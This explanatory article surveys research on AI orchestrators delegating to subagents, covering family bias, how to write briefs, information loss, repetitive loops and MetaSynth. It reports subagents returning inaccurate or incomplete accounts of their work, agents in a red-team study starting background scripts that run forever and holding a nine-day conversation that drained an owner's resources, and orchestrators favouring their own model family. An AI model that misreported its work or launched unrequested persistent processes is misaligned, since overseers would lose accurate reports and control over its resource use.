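| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B most clearly favoured its own model family. It called a copy of itself more than twice as often as it called GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored far higher on these benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 had no models from its own family in the pool and mostly called GPT-5.

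Being able to call other models lowered GPT-5's scores but raised those of the other five prompted orchestrators. GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with basic tools such as search and a code interpreter. When it could also call other models, it scored 21.2%, and its results fell on the other two benchmarks as well. Its average cost also fell, from 30.2 to 17.8 cents per task, because it gave work to a weaker model. The other five presumably improved because they could now hand hard problems to GPT-5. Defaulting to the strongest model is expensive, but it may be a reasonable way for a weak orchestrator to get the right answer.

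Newer measurements also point to a family bias. Gao and colleagues compare each orchestrator's choices with what chance would give. If a company has $k$ of the $N$ models in the pool, one of its models choosing at random would pick a relative with probability

$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}.$$

They report that orchestrators choose relatives 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as this baseline, which accounts for the number of relatives in the pool but not their quality. The displayed label seems to matter as well as the model behind it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one with a risky goal. Swapping the family labels made the orchestrators obtain that subagent's risky response nearly three times as often.

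Models from the same company also tend to use ordinary tools in similar ways. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared how often models used tools such as text recognition and image zoom on tasks they had all solved. For 14 of 24 models (58%), the model with the most similar pattern came from the same company, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. An orchestrator's preferences therefore probably depend partly on its training as well as on the task. Su and colleagues' remedy was to train a small orchestrator specifically for delegation.

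### What goes in a brief

*AOrchestra* (2026) defines a subagent by the instruction, context, tools and model that the orchestrator selects for it. The instruction includes a success criterion. The subagent works only from that instruction and context, and it can use only those tools. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it cannot carry out the subtasks itself. Soldani recommends that any instruction to an agent include the outcome, context, boundaries and evidence. Anthropic's list is an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

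These lists overlap a lot. Together, they suggest that a brief should cover the question, the material, the allowed tools, the reply format, the success criterion and when to stop.

Anthropic found out what happens without them. The orchestrator in an early version of its research system wrote briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Here is that brief next to a fuller one for the same subtask, which is only an illustration:

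| Part of the brief | "Research the semiconductor shortage" | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Unclear which shortage, or what about it | Why did carmakers run short of chips in 2021? |
| Material | None | The user wants a short history for general readers. Another subagent is covering 2025 supply chains, so leave those out. |
| Tools | No guidance | Use web search. Prefer company filings and government reports to news summaries. |
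| Format of the reply | No guidance | List up to five causes, with one sentence and the sources for each. |
| Success criterion | None | Each cause has support from at least two independent sources. |
| When to stop | No guidance | Stop when you have met the criterion or after 15 searches. Say which causes you couldn't confirm. |

The fuller brief adds perhaps a hundred tokens, far fewer than a subagent uses when it duplicates another's work. It also makes the reply easier to check, because the orchestrator can see whether each cause has two sources. The last row is important because Anthropic's early agents kept working after they had enough results, and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. If the brief allows "I couldn't confirm this" as an answer, the subagent can finish without inventing one.

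Instructions can be too specific, though. Anthropic's agents tended to use long, specific search queries that found very little, so the company told them to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them. A subagent told exactly which queries to use couldn't adjust in this way. It's usually better for the orchestrator to set a strict goal and boundaries and leave the method to the subagent, unless it already has good reason to prefer a particular method.

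### Fresh eyes and missing information

A subagent gets "fresh eyes" when the orchestrator leaves its own attempts out of the brief. If the orchestrator instead writes "The answer is 42. Please confirm", it passes on the suspect answer and hints that the subagent should agree.

A reviewer usually needs the original question and the proposed answer, but not the reasoning behind the answer or the orchestrator's opinion of it. In the Game of 24, seeing the proposed expression does little harm because the reviewer can check the arithmetic. When checking depends more on judgement, it's safer to have another subagent solve the problem without seeing the first answer, and then compare the two. This takes more computation because the second subagent repeats the whole subtask.

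The 2024 meta-prompt is less strict than this. When someone finds a mistake, a new expert has to compare both solutions, so it starts with a fresh context but its instructions include the mistake.

The type of subagent also matters. Soldani warns that a casually created subagent in Claude Code can inherit the conversation it is supposed to audit, and its audit is then not independent.

The same isolation causes trouble when the orchestrator omits something the subagent needs, as Suzgun and Kalai occasionally saw GPT-4 do. This is an easy mistake because the orchestrator's own prompt contains the full history, so a phrase like "use the corrected figure" is clear there. The subagent's prompt doesn't include the figure, so its reply may be a request for clarification, which uses up a round, or a guess.

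Information loss can build up when subagents brief further subagents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harness as a Language* using StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's academic year in 1,284 consecutive tasks. An agent that ran out of context handed the remaining tasks to a new subagent, which later did the same. One exam question depended on an invented mathematical rule from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. The agents' original instructions were to keep a record of their work and search it before answering such questions.

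In one of the systems they compared, each agent had to copy these instructions into the next brief by hand. In the run that Li and colleagues trace in detail, the first handover lost most of the section on record-keeping. By the 17th level, that section was gone and only one item of the search advice remained. At the 31st level, the agent facing the exam question still had notes about a task it had finished long before. It answered from ordinary mathematics without searching and got the question wrong. All 12 runs with hand-copied instructions, across two versions of the system, failed this question.

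Li and colleagues' own system stores the instructions and the history as variables in a programming environment, so an agent can pass them on by name without retyping them. It answered the question correctly in 5 of 6 runs. It passed 72.5% of all the tasks that needed information from more than 50 tasks earlier, compared with 38.5% for their own version of the hand-copying system. These runs used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. A stronger model might copy more faithfully, but passing text by name removes the need to copy it.

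### What gets lost in the reply

Subagents also leave things out of their reports. Li and colleagues ran experiments on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email. An orchestrator gave tasks to subagents one after another and used their reports to improve the instructions for later subagents. In the comparison system, each subagent had to write its own account of its work. The researchers read the full records of 24 subagents and found that every returned account omitted or changed something.

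In one case, the task was to mark as read all messages in a Gmail inbox and outbox from before the previous month. The subagent took ten turns and hit four errors. In one turn, it marked the unread inbox threads as read, then got an error on an outbox thread that was already marked. Two turns later, it repeated the whole procedure and found no unread inbox threads because it had already marked them. It had reset its history at the start of most turns, so the history it returned covered only the last turn.

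The benchmark graded this task as passed. But the returned history suggests that there was nothing to mark in the inbox, and it shows none of the four errors. An orchestrator reading it would have no reason to change the instructions, and the next subagent could run into the same errors.

Other histories had smaller faults. One subagent's output listed the directory `/home/`, but its report gave `/home/cody/`. Another subagent took 15 turns and returned a single entry.

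It's unclear how much unreliable reports hurt performance. Li and colleagues' system, in which subagents return the actual history by reference, passed 74.2% of the AppWorld tasks, and the comparison system passed 71.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The evidence that reports are unreliable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this lowers the score. Unreliable reports matter most when the orchestrator needs to know how a subagent got its result, such as when diagnosing a failure.

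Anthropic recommends a similar fix for what it calls the "game of telephone". Subagents save long outputs such as code or reports in external storage and send the orchestrator a short reference. This keeps the full version available and uses fewer tokens than copying it through the history.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's account describes how delegation failed in a real product and how the company responded. A user's question goes to an orchestrator, the "lead agent", which makes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then creates subagents that search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent decides whether to create more subagents or finish, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end.

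Early versions delegated far too much. They created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic made most of its corrections in the prompts. Besides requiring fuller briefs, it gave the lead agent explicit rules for how much effort to spend:

| Type of question | Subagents | Tool calls for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
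| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 |
| Complex research | more than 10 | no set figure, but clearly divided responsibilities |

Anthropic also instructed agents to look through all the available tools first and to prefer specialised tools to general ones. Human testers noticed that agents kept choosing websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, so Anthropic added guidance on source quality. Running three to five subagents in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

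With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. If the 90.2% is a relative improvement, as the wording suggests, then the system would have scored about 76% if the single agent had scored 40%.

The multi-agent system also used more tokens. Anthropic says that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic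 also doesn't separate the effects of the individual rules, so we can't tell how much the better briefs contributed.

Anthropic advised against this design for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said that most coding tasks had less work that could be done in parallel than research did. Coding has since become one of the main uses of subagents. But the advice about shared context still makes sense, because the more a subagent needs to know about the rest of the task, the more the orchestrator has to copy into its brief.

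## How delegation stalls in repetitive loops

A bad brief usually wastes only one call, because the orchestrator can read the useless reply and write a better brief in the next round. A repetitive loop starts when the orchestrator instead follows the wasted call with a similar one. This can continue until Algorithm 1 reaches its maximum number of rounds.

Loops mostly follow four patterns. The orchestrator may send the same question again, or pass drafts back and forth between a writer and a checker. Agents may also keep exchanging messages after finishing the work, or hand a task down from one to the next without any of them doing it. The MetaSynth paper, which describes a system for generating training data, warns about such loops in orchestrators that can call any subagent.

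### The same question again

Suppose a user asks how many people a company employed in Germany in 2019, but the company has only published a worldwide figure. The orchestrator gives the question to a research subagent, which replies that it couldn't find the German figure. The orchestrator next tries an "Expert Labour Economist" and then an "Expert in German Companies". All three subagents run much the same search and find nothing.

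Each brief changes the persona and the wording but contains no new information. Because of those changes, the orchestrator hasn't strictly broken the meta-prompt's rule against repeating questions, and comparing strings wouldn't reveal the repeat.

The subagents can't break the loop because they have no memory of earlier calls. If $b_t$ is the brief in round $t$, the subagent's reply is a random draw that depends only on that brief:

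$$z_t \sim P(z \mid b_t).$$

When $b_{t+1} = b_t$, the next reply is another draw from the same distribution. Its wording may differ, but it's no more likely to be useful than the last one. A human researcher would probably object to being asked the same question a third time. A subagent can't detect the repetition, because its third call has exactly the same input as its first and only the orchestrator has a record of the earlier calls.

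This is the price of "fresh eyes": a brief that leaves out earlier attempts also leaves out any sign that they failed.

### Reject and rewrite

A cycle between a writer and a checker is useful as long as each draft fixes something. It stalls if the checker's objection never reaches the writer. For example:

1. The orchestrator asks a writer for a 100-word summary of a medical trial.
2. A checker objects that the summary leaves out the number of patients.
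3. The orchestrator sends a new brief: "Write an improved 100-word summary of this trial."
4. A fresh writer, which has seen neither the first draft nor the objection, produces a similar summary that also leaves out the number of patients.
5. The checker makes the same objection.

The objection stays in the orchestrator's history and may even be why the orchestrator wrote "improved", but the writer's prompt doesn't specify what to improve.

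Delegation can also stall when the orchestrator passes on only the latest objection. Suppose the second writer does add the number of patients, which takes the summary to 108 words. The checker rejects it for being too long. The next brief asks only for a shorter version, so the writer cuts the number of patients, and the checker's original objection applies again. Every subagent has followed its instructions. To end the loop, the orchestrator has to put both requirements in the same brief.

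Changing the checker also causes problems, because the new one has no record of what the last one accepted and may object to it. For example, one checker's feedback might be to add detail and the next one's to cut it. If their standards conflict, no draft can meet both. This is less likely when fixed rules determine what is correct, as in the Game of 24. For other tasks, including the same success criterion in every checker's brief would help.

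### How many attempts are worth making

A hypothetical calculation shows when it makes sense to keep trying. Suppose each attempt takes three calls, one to a writer and two to independent checkers, and the program allows 15 subagent calls. That leaves room for five attempts. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, all five fail with probability

$$(1-p)^5.$$

| Chance that one attempt passes | Average number of attempts needed | Chance that all five fail | Calls needed for a 95% chance of success |
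|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 15 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 17% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 87 |

The limit rarely matters when $p = 0.5$, but most runs hit it when $p = 0.1$. This happens because the task is hard for this model, even though nothing has gone wrong with the delegation and every attempt has a real chance of passing.

Stricter checking also lowers $p$. Suppose half of all drafts are good, and the two checkers reject every bad draft. If each checker also independently rejects 20% of good drafts, an attempt passes with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The chance that all five attempts fail rises from 3% to about 15%.

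The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. If the orchestrator keeps sending the same brief, whatever made the first attempt fail may make all the others fail as well. Imagine that half of all briefs are adequate, and each attempt with an adequate brief passes with probability 0.5. The other half leave out something essential, so no attempt can pass. A first attempt now passes 25% of the time overall. Treating the attempts as independent would suggest that all five fail with probability $0.75^5$, or about 24%. The true figure is

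$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^5 \approx 52\%.$$

Allowing 50 attempts would reduce this only to about 50%. In runs with a faulty brief, a higher limit only delays the failure.

Each failure is also evidence about the brief. After $n$ failures in this example, the probability that the brief is faulty is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^n} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5^n}.$$

As a made-up example, if half of all briefs can't succeed and each attempt at the others passes half the time, the chance that a brief can't succeed is 80% after two failures and 97% after five. The chance that the next attempt passes falls from 10% to 1.5%. An orchestrator that has failed twice should therefore probably look for what is missing from the brief instead of sending it a third time. The exact numbers will vary, but repeated failure should increase suspicion of the brief whenever some briefs can't succeed.

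### How a repetitive history sustains itself

The orchestrator's history shows the loop, but it may also make the loop harder to leave, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. If the history contains four rounds of review, objection and correction, another review is a natural continuation.

Xu and colleagues studied this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) by repeating a single sentence in a language model's input and measuring the probability that the model would produce it again. The probability rose with the number of copies. Repetition is therefore self-reinforcing, because each new copy becomes part of the input and makes the next copy more likely.

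Newer models have overcome this problem in many cases, according to Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, but loops have reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They cite two explanations. Pipis and colleagues (2025) attribute looping to a kind of risk aversion, in which a model avoids a correct but harder step. Duan and colleagues (2026) attribute circular reasoning to self-reinforcing attention. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input when choosing the next token.)

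Both explanations could plausibly apply to an orchestrator. Asking for another review is easier than working out that two reviewers want incompatible things, and a history full of reviews contains many examples of how to ask for one. But these studies examined text generated by a single model, not rounds of delegation in which subagents' replies keep adding new text, so they provide only indirect evidence about orchestrators.

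If this explanation is right, how the program stores the history matters. Five nearly identical exchanges give the orchestrator five examples to continue. One line saying that five reviewers rejected the draft for the same reason keeps most of the information without repeating the pattern. Suzgun and Kalai suggested summarising the history to save money, and doing so might also help the orchestrator leave a loop.

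### Talk with no end

CAMEL, a 2023 system from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, provided an early example of endless conversation between agents. It paired an agent playing a user who gives instructions with an assistant agent that carries them out, with no orchestrator above them. Its developers found that the agents sometimes thanked each other or said goodbye over and over without making progress. In some cases, the agents acknowledged the loop in their messages but still didn't get out of it. The developers gave the agents a marker for declaring a task complete and capped the number of messages.

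Something similar happened with much newer models in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which AI agents ran small shops in the company's offices. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, a manager called Seymour Cash, which set targets, ruled on financial requests and discussed strategy with Claudius in a Slack channel. Employees sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night and had drifted to "eternal transcendence".

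In the messages that Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius then offers "the ultimate final response and conclusion" and repeats much of Cash's message. Both agents wrote as if the conversation were ending, but that doesn't end it if the other agent replies to every message.

Cash was a manager, but not an orchestrator in the sense of the 2024 design, because it didn't split a question into subtasks and combine the results into a final answer. Running a shop has no final answer. Cash and Claudius also used the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. A manager with the same tendencies as its employee is poorly placed to end their conversation. Anthropic eventually reduced the all-night talk with what it calls "more aggressive prompting".

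Shapira and colleagues tried to produce loops on purpose. Their study gave several agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Neither agent was in charge of the other. A researcher who didn't own the agents made four attempts:

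| Request | Stated end point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ash should keep checking for recently changed files | When nothing has changed | Ash waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped |
| Ash should write the time of its last check in a file, and monitor that file for staleness | None | Ash started two background scripts that would run forever, and announced that setup was complete |
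| Ash should compare notes with Flux on their recent projects | None | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes |
| Ash and Flux should answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question | None | The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens |

The first request had an end point that Ash could check, and Ash stopped when it got there. The last request required a new question in every reply, so each message gave the other agent a reason to send another, and neither agent had the job of deciding when to stop. Agents can sometimes stop without a stated end point, as the third attempt shows, but this is unreliable.

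During the nine-day conversation, Ash and Flux started designing a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. Because the content changed, the conversation wasn't a strict repetitive loop. It used sixty thousand tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day, so a long-running conversation isn't necessarily expensive. The background processes may matter more. These included Ash's two scripts and a scheduled job that Flux set up to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Shapira and colleagues also treat the relay as a possible attack, because it let someone else use up the owner's computing resources.

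The incident that prompted the experiment shows that anecdotes can mislead. The agents had seemed to be stuck in a loop, and Flux's owner panicked and shut it down. But a person had actually been sending messages every few turns to keep them going.

In Suzgun and Kalai's design, only the orchestrator can end a run, because only it can return a final answer. Their meta-prompt instructs it to seek confirmation before it answers, but a checker can only approve or reject the current draft, and the writer has no say in whether another draft is worthwhile. If the checker keeps objecting, the orchestrator has to decide that the remaining objections don't matter, and the meta-prompt has no rule for making that decision.

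### Tasks that nobody does

When subagents can call subagents of their own, they can also keep passing a task down a chain without working on it. *ReDel* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for building these recursive systems, describes two common failures. In "overcommitment", an agent tries to do an overly complex task by itself, often filling its context window with retrieved information. In "undercommitment", an agent does no work and delegates the task it was given. Repeated undercommitment produces long chains of agents, which are easy to see in the toolkit's diagrams of which agent called which. The paper found both failures in systems built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

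Suppose an orchestrator gives a subagent the task "plan a three-day trip to Lisbon". The subagent has the same standing advice to delegate complex tasks, so it creates a "travel expert" and gives it the same task. The travel expert creates an "itinerary specialist", and so on. Each new agent starts with a fresh context that contains a reasonable-looking request but no record that the agents above it received the same request and passed it on.

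Unlike in the other loops, the repetition in these chains doesn't appear in the orchestrator's history, because the orchestrator has made one call and is waiting for the reply. The whole chain takes place within round 1, so a round limit that counts only the orchestrator's outputs would never take effect. A limit on nesting, such as Claude Code's, stops the chain from growing, but the agent at the bottom still has to do the work.

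*ReDel* also suggests that a stronger tendency to delegate can lead to undercommitment. Telling agents to delegate more might therefore reduce overcommitment, which resembles Zhu and colleagues' "pseudo-orchestration", but it could make undercommitment worse if the instruction reaches every level, because each level might pass the task on. *AOrchestra* avoids this conflict by preventing its orchestrator from carrying out subtasks and creating subagents to do so.

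### How common loops are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. Human experts read records of about 150 runs and developed a list of 14 types of failure. A language model then used the list to label a larger collection, which reached 1,642 records from seven systems in the latest version of the paper.

Step repetition, in which agents needlessly repeat completed steps, was the most common type of failure, at 15.7% of the total. Failure to recognise when to stop accounted for another 12.4%.

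The percentages for all 14 types add up to 100%, so they are apparently shares of failures, not of runs. One run can have several failures, so a type's share of runs can be much higher than its share of failures. If runs averaged three types of failure each, for example, a type that made up 15.7% of failures would appear in about 47% of runs. Repetition is therefore common relative to other failures, but these figures don't measure how often a run gets stuck.

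The overall shares also don't isolate orchestrators, because they combine seven systems with different designs. Some had a central coordinator, such as the planner in the coding system HyperAgent or the orchestrator in Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system. Others, such as MetaGPT, moved work through a set sequence of roles.

A system's structure may affect whether step repetition can occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their information private. The paper compares its list of failures with that of Cemri and colleagues, and argues that step repetition requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context.

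This fits the delegation loop even though subagents have their own contexts, because their calls all belong to one process that the orchestrator runs, and the repetition builds up in that process's history. However, agents with separate contexts can still have unproductive exchanges. Ash and Flux, for example, ran on separate machines with separate memories and still talked for nine days.

Central control does seem to reduce oscillation, a loop in which answers keep switching back and forth. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They compared versions that differed in only one feature on the same questions. Adding a hierarchy reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate. A group can stop oscillating by settling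 on the wrong answer. Access to retrieved evidence did reduce the failure rate, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. This is consistent with the calculation about faulty briefs, since more discussion can't supply a fact that none of the agents has.

### Repetition in successful runs

An agent can repeat steps without being stalled. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT problems. In these runs, a single agent with tools and no orchestrator tried to find the causes of software outages, but the same question arises of whether repeated steps are a sign of failure.

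Sebin and colleagues found step repetition in over 90% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, repetition was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. They therefore class repetition as a non-fatal flaw. They suggest that this kind of work requires some repetition, because an agent might query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is stabilising, and that Gemini-3-Flash sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat steps enough.

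That explanation is doubtful for these runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) analyses what appear to be the same runs in more detail. The agent worked from a saved snapshot of each incident, so querying the same measurement twice would have returned the same numbers. Jha, Arora and colleagues accept that an agent could usefully return to old data with a new hypothesis, but they found no evidence of this. Most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent sent again without fixing the mistake. About 12% of all tool calls by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, duplicated earlier ones. It seems more likely that agents succeeded despite the repetition than because of it.

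Either way, repetition on its own was a poor predictor of failure. Jha and colleagues give these figures for Gemini-3-Flash:

| Type of failure | Share of successful runs | Share of failed runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Step repetition | 71% | 59% |
| Incorrect verification | 14% | 66% |

A program that stopped every run with repeated steps would have stopped 71% of the successful ones. Incorrect verification, where the agent wrongly confirms its own answer, was nearly five times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. For Kimi-K2, failing to recognise when to stop was also more common in failed runs, by 43 percentage points.

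Some stalls involve little repetition. In roughly a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs, the agent drifted from its task. Often a tool returned a minor error, and the agent stopped investigating the outage to debug its own investigation scripts. Each step can be new, and each fix can work, without bringing the agent closer to diagnosing the outage.

Pitre and colleagues found a similar overlap between successful and failed debates. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of failed debates and only 37% of successful ones. The outcome depended most on whether the agents corrected their mistakes, which a count of errors or repeated messages doesn't measure.

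Whether repeating a brief is useful also depends on what the subagent can access. In the strict 2024 design, repeating a brief adds no information. But a subagent in a current coding product can usually read files and run programs. An orchestrator might send "run the tests and report any failures" five times in a healthy run because the code has changed each time. A second call is probably wasted if the code hasn't changed.

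## Required agents and example calls in MetaSynth

One way to prevent repetitive loops is to give the orchestrator fewer choices. *MetaSynth* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2024 delegation loop, but its meta-prompt adds required agents, which the orchestrator must always call, and example calls, which show it what to send them. According to the paper, the procedure risks falling into degenerative loops without these constraints.

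MetaSynth writes training data for other models. Its orchestrator and subagents are all copies of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Together they produce documents of about 400 words on finance or biomedicine, which Riaz and colleagues use to train Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

The documents have to differ from one another, which is hard for a model that gets the same request many times. Riaz and colleagues compare MetaSynth with template prompting, in which Claude 3 Sonnet receives five real documents and everything it has written so far, and is asked for something different. Four of the five finance samples they print from template prompting open with a remark about the changing financial "landscape". The five MetaSynth samples are the story of a cryptocurrency fraud, a profile of a club for billionaire families, a newspaper article on a banking scandal, a report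 on a takeover and a legal memorandum.

### One cycle

A MetaSynth run starts from seeds, which are either keywords or real documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. With real documents as seeds, it goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends the full text of the seed documents to a Seed Keyword Extraction Expert, which returns a list of keywords.
2. It chooses a writer, such as a Domain Expert in finance, and sends it the keywords and any suggestions from earlier reviews. The writer returns a document.
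3. It sends the document to a Summarizer Expert, which returns a three-line summary.
4. It sends this summary, along with the summaries of all the earlier documents, to a Content Analyst Expert. The analyst judges whether the new document is different enough and suggests what to write next.
5. If the analyst objects, the orchestrator rejects the document and asks another expert to write a new one from scratch, using the analyst's feedback. If the analyst approves, the orchestrator gets a second expert's agreement and then outputs the document.

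Steps 2 to 5 repeat for each document, so a run is longer than in Suzgun and Kalai's experiments, where the orchestrator answered one question per run. MetaSynth's orchestrator has to keep count of its documents and output an end marker after the last one.

### The growing record

The analyst has no memory, so the orchestrator has to copy every earlier summary into each comparison brief. For the 50th document, this means copying 49 summaries, or 147 lines. If a summary is 75 tokens long (an assumed figure), the earlier summaries in a 50-document run add up to

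$$75 \times (0 + 1 + \cdots + 49) = 75 \times 1{,}225 \approx 92{,}000$$

tokens. Comparing the full documents, at about 530 tokens each, would take around 649,000.

Comparing summaries therefore takes about a seventh as much compute, but the analyst never compares the documents themselves. Two documents could share most of their sentences and still have different summaries. Riaz and colleagues acknowledge this in the analyst's instructions, where they call the summaries "just a proxy".

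The orchestrator also rereads these copies, because each comparison brief stays in the history. By the end of the run, the history contains the first summary about 50 times. Any copying mistake stays there too, and the orchestrator may repeat it in the next brief.

The record covers only one run. To produce data faster, Riaz and colleagues ran 64 threads at once, each independently writing up to 50 documents from its own seeds, so the analyst compared each document with at most 49 others. At 50 documents per run, their full set of about 47,000 would take about 940 runs. Nothing in the prompts would stop two runs from producing nearly the same document, so variety across runs has to come from the seeds.

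Within a run, the growing record makes it harder for a document to pass. Suppose the keywords support 60 distinct topics, each writer picks one at random, and the analyst rejects any topic already used. The first draft is certain to pass. For the 50th document only 11 topics are left, so it takes $60/11 \approx 5.5$ drafts on average. The whole run needs an average of

$$60\left(\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{59} + \cdots + \frac{1}{11}\right) \approx 105$$

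drafts to produce 50 documents. If each brief named an unused topic, 50 drafts could be enough. This is a toy example, but it shows why the analyst's suggestions matter more as the run goes on.

### What is fixed and what is free

MetaSynth uses one meta-prompt to generate documents and another to generate instructions, which are questions or tasks about a finished document's content. Claude 3 Sonnet then answers them to create more training data.

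| | Writing documents | Writing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Required agents | Seed Keyword Extraction Expert, Summarizer Expert, Content Analyst Expert | Document Transformation Expert, Persona Suggestion Expert, Question Generation Expert, Complexity Expert, Question Editor Expert |
| Example calls | One for each required agent, and one for a Domain Expert | One for each required agent |
| Left to the orchestrator | Who writes, who gives the second opinion, any other experts and personas | Who checks the questions, any other experts |
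| Requested limit | 256 rounds | 128 rounds |

In the instructions stage, the first required agent rewrites the document to make it easier to ask questions about. The second lists people who would find the document interesting, and the third writes questions from their points of view. The Complexity Expert then suggests how to make each question harder, and the Question Editor Expert makes the changes.

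Suzgun and Kalai required confirmation, but any expert could give it. Their only example call, about the distance between two points, shows how to format a call but is unlikely to help a model decide what to include in a brief about, say, a sonnet.

The example calls in MetaSynth are closer to forms. Each contains a fixed description of the subagent's job and slots for the material it needs. The summariser's has one slot, for the text of the document. The analyst's has slots for the newest summary, all the earlier summaries and the current keywords, and it lists what the analyst has to return:

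- a verdict on whether the new document is different enough, with the main similarities and differences
- specific suggestions for the next document
- new keywords that are related to the current ones but distinct from them
- a change of topic, if recent documents have concentrated on a few keywords
- a new persona, format or perspective for the writer.

The orchestrator still has a lot of freedom. Riaz and colleagues tell it that the listed experts are only examples and that it should consult "completely new kinds of experts" as the task demands. In their example of a possible run on a document about agriculture and health, the orchestrator calls the required agents plus a healthcare expert, an agriculture expert, and an Evaluation Expert that rejects the first set of questions as too easy.

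The use of the required agents is also enforced only by the prompt. MetaSynth uses essentially the 2024 algorithm, so the program would accept a document even if the orchestrator skipped the analyst.

### Why the constraints might prevent loops

The claim about loops is plausible, but Riaz and colleagues report no test of it. They don't run MetaSynth without the required agents or without the example calls, and they don't report how often either version got stuck. The rest of this explanation is therefore an inference from the prompts.

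A required call makes the orchestrator change steps. With free delegation, it can respond to weak drafts by repeatedly requesting new ones. In MetaSynth, each new document has to go to the summariser and then to the analyst, so an orchestrator that follows the prompt can't request three drafts in a row. The order of these calls also follows from the slots, because the orchestrator can't fill in the analyst's form properly without a new summary, which requires a new document.

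This could also make models' tendency to continue patterns useful. After ten documents, the history contains ten rounds of writing, summarising and comparing, and the natural continuation is to do the same for an eleventh. The history is still very repetitive, but repeating this pattern produces documents.

An example call mainly reduces wasted rounds. With a slot for the earlier summaries, the orchestrator is more likely to include them, so the analyst is less likely to reply that it has nothing to compare. The fixed format should also help the program find the brief, and so reduce error messages.

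*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later data-writing system from Meta, provides some indirect evidence about format. An automated search rewrote the system's prompts over 233 attempts, and the share of generated questions that met the target rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One change was a strict format for marking schemes, because entries such as the text "+8" instead of the number 8 had been causing failures. The search also changed several other instructions, including rules about what the questions should test, so it isn't clear how much the format contributed.

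The analyst's feedback is probably the most important part. In the reject-and-rewrite loops described earlier, the checker's objection often didn't reach the next writer. MetaSynth requires the analyst to return specific suggestions, and the Domain Expert's form has a slot for suggestions from another expert. In the toy example with 60 topics, this feedback would let the writer pick a topic that is still free instead of picking one at random.

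Riaz and colleagues also hypothesize that the analyst, the record of earlier documents, and their method of choosing new seeds all contribute to the variety in their documents. The seed method aims for varied topics that don't drift too far from the original ones.

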